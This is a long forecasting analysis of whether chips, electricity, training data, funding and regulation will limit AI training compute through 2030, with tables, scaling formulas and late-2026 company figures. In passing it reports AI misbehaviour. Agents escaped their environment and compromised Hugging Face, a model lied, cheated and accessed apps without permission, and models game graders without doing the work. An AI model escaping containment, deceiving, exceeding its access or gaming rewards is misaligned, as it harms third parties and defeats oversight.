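The 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold comes partly from selling more chips and partly from making each chip more powerful. The first row below uses Epoch AI's sales estimates, the second uses its 2025 supercomputer study, as Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises it, and the third uses its *AI chips*.

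| Comparison | Total computing power | Number of chips | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sales, end of 2022 to end of 2023 | ×5.8 | ×2.7 | ×2.2 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | ×2.5 | ×1.6 | ×1.6 |
| Broadcom's TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | ×2 | ×1.65 | ×1.2 |

Nvidia's jump in 2023 came largely from the switch from the A100 to the H100, and a switch like that happens only once per chip generation. The next one, to Rubin, is only beginning. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, so a slow quarter before then is weak evidence about the trend. Broadcom's growth came mostly from volume, and the company expects more growth. Its forecast for quarterly AI chip revenue rose from $10.7 billion to $21.7 billion within two quarters, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

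The number of chips depends on factories, while the power of each chip depends on design and progress in manufacturing. These are linked because designers often make a chip more powerful by making it bigger, and doubling a package's area at least halves the number that fit on a wafer. Better chips don't necessarily use less memory per unit of computing. The H100 had 80 gigabytes, and the B300 has about 115 for each H100's worth of computing.

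TSMC plans to package 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, twice the 2026 figure, an increase of about 41% a year. If each chip also became 1.6 times as powerful every year and its package stayed the same size, total computing power would rise 2.3-fold a year. If packages grew 20% a year in area, fewer would fit on each wafer, and total computing power would rise 1.9-fold a year. Packaging plans alone therefore suggest growth somewhat below the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

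The size of the largest training runs depends on the total stock of chips, which keeps rising even when sales are flat. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold, they would reach 33 million in 2026. The table assumes that one developer can use a fifth of the stock for six months, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, and that no chips wear out.

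| Yearly growth in sales after 2026 | World stock at end of 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 million | 4.7e29 FLOP |
| 1.5-fold | 460 million | 1.2e30 FLOP |
| 2-fold | 1.05 billion | 2.7e30 FLOP |
| 2.5-fold | 2.2 billion | 5.5e30 FLOP |

Even if chip sales did not grow, there would be enough chips for a run more than twice the size of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2024. The 13 GW of electricity that one US developer might have allows about 4.6e29 FLOP, almost the same as the figure in the top row. Chips would therefore limit the largest run before electricity did only if sales stopped growing or fell, or if developers needed so many chips to serve customers that much less than a fifth of the stock was left for the run.

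### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since late 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for that market. These chips made up about 15% of its sales while they were legal. In April 2025, new restrictions on one of them, the H20, left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 chips it could not sell. Each has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so together they equalled around 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of that year.

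At the end of 2025 Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s, probably for Chinese customers. They made up a larger share of the stock's computing power, about 3.5%, but Nvidia could still sell them. Epoch AI expected H200 sales in China during 2026.

So far, export controls have changed who gets the chips much more than how many there are. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Because the leading developers are American, tighter controls on China may slightly increase the supply available to them, as happened with HBM in 2025. A forecast about Chinese models would need to treat the controls as a serious constraint.

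### A disruption in Taiwan

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake in Taiwan could do far more damage, because TSMC dominates both advanced wafers and packaging. TSMC has fabs in Arizona, but some of their wafers may have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI. Logic leaves the fab roughly ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, so sales would hold up for only a couple of months if production stopped.

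Suppose sales were doubling every year and production stopped for all of 2028, then resumed where it had left off. The stock at the end of 2030 would be about 520 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.05 billion, a one-year delay. If the plants were permanently lost at the end of 2027, the stock would stay near 120 million. A fifth of that stock could still support a training run of 3e29 FLOP, but there would be little further growth before 2030 because replacement plants would take years to build and bring to full output.

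Estimating the chance of such a disruption takes political and geological judgement, which chip data cannot supply. A risk of 2% a year, for example, adds up to about 8% over four years. Forecasters should estimate this risk separately, because a trend fitted to years without a disruption does not include it.

### Whether new capacity will arrive in time

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in long-term agreements. In *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, Roach (2026) reports that the company's chief executive called 2027 the worst year. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this and sign long contracts, so its forecast should carry somewhat less weight. But Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner,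 also expects DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030, and doesn't expect new capacity to really rebalance the market before 2028.

Memory makers also have reason to limit supply, because past booms ended in price collapses. The market researcher IDC (2026) lists deliberate "supply discipline" among the causes of the shortage.

One reason to expect a timely response is that AI companies can pay high prices for memory. The components of an H200 cost about $3,480, and Epoch AI puts the chip's price at around $25,000. If memory makes up 60% of the component cost, doubling its price would add only about 8% to the price of the chip. Phone makers are much less able to absorb such an increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

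Money on that scale is already bringing forward new plants. SK Hynix is raising its investment by about a third this year, to at least $30 billion. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, reports that the company has moved up the schedule for its largest site but warned that even this would not meet projected demand. Packaging is an encouraging precedent, because capacity went from nearly sold out to slightly slack within a few months in 2025. The latest estimate of packaging capacity for the end of 2026 is above the 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month that Epoch AI took from earlier industry reports.

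Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects 2028 to be the turning point for memory, as new plants start up. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that some investors fear a surplus by then. That fear could prolong the shortage if it led manufacturers to delay their plans. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-2026 and late October, despite record profits.

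Almost everyone expects supply to be tight in 2027, so the two sides disagree mainly about 2028 to 2030. Chip sales seem more likely to grow 1.5- to 2-fold in 2027, with some recovery in growth from 2028, than to stop growing or to continue their 2.5-fold trend. Slow growth in 2027 would be poor evidence of a lasting plateau, because the plants meant to relieve the shortage would not yet be running at full output.

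## The data limit

A training run of 2e29 FLOP requires enough data to train on. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that data was the most uncertain of the four constraints it examined. The upper end of its range for the largest run that data would allow is over 3,000 times the lower end.

### Why larger models need more data

Researchers often describe a model's prediction error, or loss, with this formula:

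L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third, so a developer who enlarges only the model gains less from each increase.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that α and β are nearly equal, which means that parameters and data should grow in proportion. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar compute budget, because it trained on four times as much data, as Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) recount in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. This is the origin of the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call "compute-optimal". At six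 FLOP per parameter per token, compute is C = 6ND, and substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6)

Training with 2e29 FLOP would take 820 trillion tokens, the same number as in the latency estimate. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute needs only twice the data.

Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, five times that ratio, the same compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. This table applies both ratios to the path that Epoch AI's 2024 study gives for the largest training run.

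| Year | Largest run | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6.4e26 FLOP | 46 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 2027 | 2.6e27 FLOP | 93 trillion | 210 trillion |
| 2028 | 1.1e28 FLOP | 190 trillion | 430 trillion |
| 2029 | 4.4e28 FLOP | 380 trillion | 860 trillion |
| 2030 | 1.8e29 FLOP | 770 trillion | 1,700 trillion |

The table treats the whole run as pretraining. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need 29% fewer tokens.

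### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web. It estimates that Google indexes about 250 billion pages, each with 7,000 bytes of plain text, and counts four bytes to a token, which gives 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each number included, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

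Much of this text is too low in quality to be worth using. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. But developers can also train a model on good text several times. After adjusting for both quality and repetition, Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

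A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a compute-optimal training run of 2.7e28 FLOP, and 1,000 trillion is enough for 3e29. Human text alone would therefore be enough for a 2e29 FLOP run only if the stock is near the top of the estimated range. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to use up the stock in 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032), or a year earlier if models are trained on five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still thought that human text could run out before 2030, but that data as a whole would not.

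Such dates have changed before. The 2022 estimate was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that training on the same text more than once did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

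Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used up the text. With 300 trillion tokens, a developer could still use 2e29 FLOP by training a model with 110 trillion parameters, 2.7 times the compute-optimal size. In Epoch AI's simple model of this strategy, the gains eventually level off, but only after they equal the gains from about 100 times more compute with ample data. Such a large model would be expensive to run, however.

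### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure what repetition costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula in which each pass is worth a little less than the one before:

effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

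U is the amount of unique data and R the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Newer experiments are less encouraging about heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But at up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth only half as much as a new one after four or five passes. Five passes would then be worth about three times the unique data, compared with 4.5 times under the older formula. At 16 passes, these models did worse than ones that had read a much smaller dataset once, which the older formula does not allow for.

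The number of passes needed for a run of 820 trillion tokens depends on how much of the web is usable. If 40% of the 510 trillion tokens is good enough, the run needs about four passes. If only 10% is, it needs about 16, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that most of the extra passes would be useless or harmful. Their models had at most about two billion parameters, so applying their results to a run this large is a long extrapolation.

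Developers can also get more from limited data by changing the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute. They penalised large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages a model from memorising its data, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.2 times as much data to do as well. When they gave an existing model further training in mathematics, similar methods worked better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion.

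A fivefold gain in data efficiency would cut the data needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run from 820 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion. But 820 trillion tokens is four million times as much data as the main experiments used, so the gain may not hold at that scale. It also requires extra compute, which will be scarce too.

### Images, video and private data

Images and video could plausibly triple the available data, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Since compute grows with the square of data, that would allow a training run with nine times the compute. The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens an image is worth. One model of the time encoded each image as 1,024 tokens, while the most efficient methods needed about 32. The estimate also assumes that training on video makes a model better at tasks people want it for, such as reasoning, which little research has tested.

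Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and the data belongs to competing companies. Paying people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

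### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. It is harder to produce text that a new model can learn something from.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two by training over 1,000 models. At the larger data budgets, a mix of one-third model-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse. Synthetic text also helped less as models grew, which is discouraging for frontier developers, though the largest model tested had only three billion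 parameters.

Training on model output also risks model collapse, in which rare material disappears and errors build up over many generations of models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model writes 1,000 texts, including the fact at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the fact. If none does, a new model trained only on those texts cannot learn it.

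In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models did worse on the original text and produced sentences the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

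Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models. They trained successive generations of small models on children's stories. The error rose every time when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. The mathematics of a simpler, linear model shows why. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + .... With accumulation, new output makes up a shrinking share of the data, so the total grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... and never exceeds 1.65 times the error added in the first round.

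This does not settle whether synthetic data can keep producing gains. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. A model may stop improving without getting worse, so both results can be true. Kang and colleagues looked for such a stall and found no sign of it in models trained on rephrased text, but some signs in models trained on synthetic textbooks.

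Developers also can't simply avoid model output. *Future of AI Models* (2025) cites a study that found AI-generated material in 74% of new web pages. Many of those pages may still be mostly human work, and developers keep copies of the older web. Model collapse therefore seems much more likely to make new web text less valuable than to make models worse by 2030.

Good synthetic data also takes compute to generate. Epoch AI estimated, speculatively, that generating it could take as much compute as the training itself. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the amount a run needs delays it by six months.

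### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the developers of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while practicing on them. Developers instead need tasks with checkable answers and realistic environments where models can attempt them.

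A task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the result. The environment is the setting in which the model works, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use them, and found these prices in early 2026:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
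| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

More than 35 companies sell environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Spending all of that on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

The compute used to train on a task costs more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. Using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in making them look cheap by comparison, and a developer probably pays less than $15 to generate a million tokens on its own chips. At $2,400 of compute per task, a developer with $10 billion of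 compute for reinforcement learning would need about 4 million tasks to use it all. Those tasks would cost about $4 billion at $1,000 each, which a company with that much compute could probably afford.

Quality is harder to buy than quantity. A model learns by comparing successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%, so fewer of the existing tasks remain useful as models improve. Graders also need repeated fixes, because models find ways to score well without doing the work. Several interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work,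 including whether they had asked a model to do it.

Developers need fewer tasks if each one is longer. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that the length of models' attempts is growing fivefold a year. If that continues, the compute used on each task will grow at the same rate, and developers could expand reinforcement learning fivefold a year without buying more tasks. But a task that takes a week is much harder to write and grade than one that takes an hour.

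### What a shortage could hold back

Data is unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. Developers have several partial remedies for a data shortage, and a training run of 2e29 FLOP needs only two or three of them to work moderately well. A shortage is more likely to make progress uneven.

The data limit is clearest in physical work. A developer can run 64 attempts at a programming task at once and discard the failures. But each attempt at a laboratory procedure or a repair uses up materials and happens in real time, and simulations help only where they are accurate. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects the physical parts of research to advance less by 2030 than the digital parts.

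Models are also harder to train on work that is hard to grade. Even in programming, tests can show that code runs but not that its design is sensible, and no such test exists for whether a research question is good. Developers can have another model grade the work, but the model being trained may then learn to produce whatever scores well, even if it isn't good. How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to grade.

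Most developers of frontier models no longer say how much data they use, so forecasters must rely on indirect signs. Reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes give the number of training tokens and the number of passes over the data. If developers began training large models on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, or making many more than four passes, text would probably have become scarce, because both choices use computing power less efficiently.

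Too little compute should slow progress nearly everywhere. If good training tasks were scarce instead, mathematics and coding scores would keep rising while results on work that people have to judge, such as Epoch AI's office tasks, stayed flat. If that pattern lasted two years while training compute still grew at least threefold a year, it would be fairly strong evidence that compute was no longer the main constraint on work that people have to judge.

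## The limits set by money and politics

Electricity, chips and data determine how large a training run could be in 2030, but someone also has to pay for it, and governments have to allow it. By late 2026 investors were worried about returns on AI spending, and the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace.

### A test of whether the spending pays for itself

Developers spend money on compute, which gives them more capable models. Customers pay more for those models, and the revenue helps fund the next, larger round of spending. Until AI revenue covers the cost of the equipment that produced it, the rest has to come from investors who expect further growth or from a company's other businesses, such as Google's advertising.

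Suppose equipment costs C and lasts L years, and a share m of each dollar of revenue remains after running costs. To recover the cost, yearly revenue R must satisfy R × m × L = C, so

yearly revenue needed = capital spending / (useful life × gross margin)

For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The total of up to $740 billion is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The table gives the yearly revenue, in billions of dollars, needed to recover this spending under assumed lifetimes and margins.

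| Useful life | 40% margin | 50% margin | 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 463 | 370 | 308 |
| 5 years | 370 | 296 | 247 |
| 6 years | 308 | 247 | 206 |

The margin in this formula must exclude the cost of the equipment, or the test counts that cost twice. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, for example, is what remains after paying for compute, research and staff, so using it here would give an alarming but meaningless figure of $987 billion.

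In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. The OpenAI figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Together that is $108 billion a year, a little over a third of the $296 billion in the middle of the table. If only three-quarters of the spending is for AI, the requirement drops to $222 billion and the two companies' revenue is about half of it. (Amazon also builds warehouses, for instance.)

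The comparison is rough because it leaves out the four companies' own AI revenue from subscriptions and better-targeted advertising, and includes revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI spend elsewhere. Adding the four's cloud revenue would not fix this, because some of it is rent from AI developers and would be counted twice.

The test also covers only one year's spending and allows investors no return. With a 10% yearly return, the $296 billion becomes $390 billion. And each new year of spending adds its own requirement. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If it then stays there, the sums look like this, again with a five-year life and a 50% margin:

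| Year | Revenue needed for equipment bought since 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, if revenue doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.3 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.7 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would still fall slightly short of the requirement in 2030, while tripling every year would take it past the requirement in 2029. Both companies' revenue has recently more than doubled each year, but four more years of such growth would be extraordinary for companies this large.

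Faster growth in compute makes the test harder to pass. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers' share of the world's chips stops rising, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about eight times what the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. A shortage of money will therefore probably slow the growth of compute by about the end of the decade, even if power and chips are available.

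### The evidence in late 2026

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so competition is already passing some of the gains from better models to customers.

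The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its long-term deals. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether the company can pay its bills.

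Anthropic's long-term commitments are a better guide to the risk. They total $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. So it can survive a bad year, though probably not several years without growth.

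OpenAI looks weaker. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is a short period to judge by.

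The large technology companies have other profits to draw on. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest fiscal year, and Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82%, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). Yet Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. The spending affects cash flow before it affects profits because, as *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026) points out, it reduces profits only later, through depreciation. With a five-year life, $740 billion of equipment would reduce reported profits by $148 billion a year, although the companies would already have spent the cash.

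Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. Bloomberg counts about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, as reported in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Some payments stretch over 30 years, and the total includes items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences.

Share prices fell in October and November. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor outlook from the chipmaker Intel. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second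 Straight Month* (2026).

Investors are still providing money, however. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the middle of this fall at $83 each. The price dipped below that in late November and then recovered to almost $99, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A drop in share prices makes it costlier for companies to raise money, but cuts to their spending plans or abandoned leases would be a better warning sign.

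### How a funding stop would reach capabilities

If funding stopped, it would first affect developers that depend on investors. A company losing money has to cut spending within months, and research and training are easier to cut than the inference that earns its revenue. If that company led the field, progress at the frontier might stall only until a better-funded rival caught up.

The effect on hardware would take longer. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites well under way when the money stopped would probably still open. Contracts would also keep some spending going. Meta agreed to rent its Hyperion site for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20, and promised to cover bondholders' losses if it left early, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). Nine technology companies had $1.2 trillion in leases that had not yet started, about four times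 the figure a year earlier.

If chip sales held at their estimated 2026 level through 2027, because of existing orders, and then stopped completely, the world would have about 86 million H100-equivalents. A fifth of them could still complete a 2e29 FLOP training run in six months. But at an assumed $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the run would cost about $70 billion, which few companies would risk just after investors had lost confidence. However, a crash would leave idle chips that surviving developers could rent cheaply.

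Methods would also keep improving if compute stopped growing. Compute and methods together produce a 14-fold gain each year, and methods alone produce a 2.8-fold gain. With methods alone, progress would continue at 39% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale, so a 131-day doubling time would lengthen to about 336 days. Over 2029 and 2030, the time horizon would then grow about 4.5-fold, which counts as slowing rather than a plateau under the forecasting question set out earlier. Growth could be slower still, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

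A funding stop in 2027 would probably show up in the best public models in 2028 or 2029. A stop in 2029 would have little effect on capabilities before the end of 2030, even if it badly damaged the companies.

### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown later, but did not ask for one immediately, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

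They asked for outside help because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, even though each might prefer that all of them slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers as agreeing on the danger, with none able to risk slowing down alone. Some have slowed a little anyway. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

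*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace of frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, outlines possible legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

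The proposal most directly relevant to the growth rate is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could then lengthen it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

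### What a 90-day wait does to the doubling time

A 90-day wait does not cost 90 days of progress, because researchers go on working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research s times as fast as the last one did. During a wait of w days, research runs at 1/s of the speed it could have had, so the company loses w(1 − 1/s) days. If a generation normally takes g days, the doubling time d becomes

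new doubling time = d × (1 + w(1 − 1/s)/g)

METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic doubled gives a rough value for s. If AI caused all of that increase over two six-month generations, each generation multiplied the speed of research by about 1.4. The table starts from a doubling time of 131 days and a six-month generation.

| Effect of each new model on research speed | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
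|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 133 days | 144 days |
| 1.4 times as fast | 134 days | 150 days |
| Twice as fast | 136 days | 163 days |
| No research possible without it | 141 days | 196 days |

In the second row, a 90-day wait from the start of 2027 would leave capabilities about six months behind by the end of 2030. The last row gives an upper limit of 16 months. Progress would still be exponential in both cases. The wait has a larger effect as AI does more of the research, so it would have the most effect on the acceleration it is meant to prevent.

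The length of a generation also matters. With four-month generations, the 150 days in the second row would become about 159. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If every such release triggered a new 90-day wait, the waits would overlap, and researchers would always work with a model about three months old.

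*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a more detailed model and gets an effect of similar size. It assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Under these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement, so he has no obvious reason to understate how much delay is needed. However, his estimates come from wide distributions.

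Lifland also estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the field reaches a given capability.

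### Regulatory capture and the government's position

Critics accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made that charge against the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and evaluators cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and a limit on pace could protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic wants to help set the speed of a race it is winning.

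Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. An established company usually wants one national rule and protection from lawsuits, but Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Other critics think the plan requires too little of Anthropic. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

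Whether anyone will enact a binding rule matters more to a forecast than Amodei's motives. The US government has sent mixed signals. The November essay credits the White House with supporting embedded evaluators and setting up a hotline to China for reporting incidents. In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

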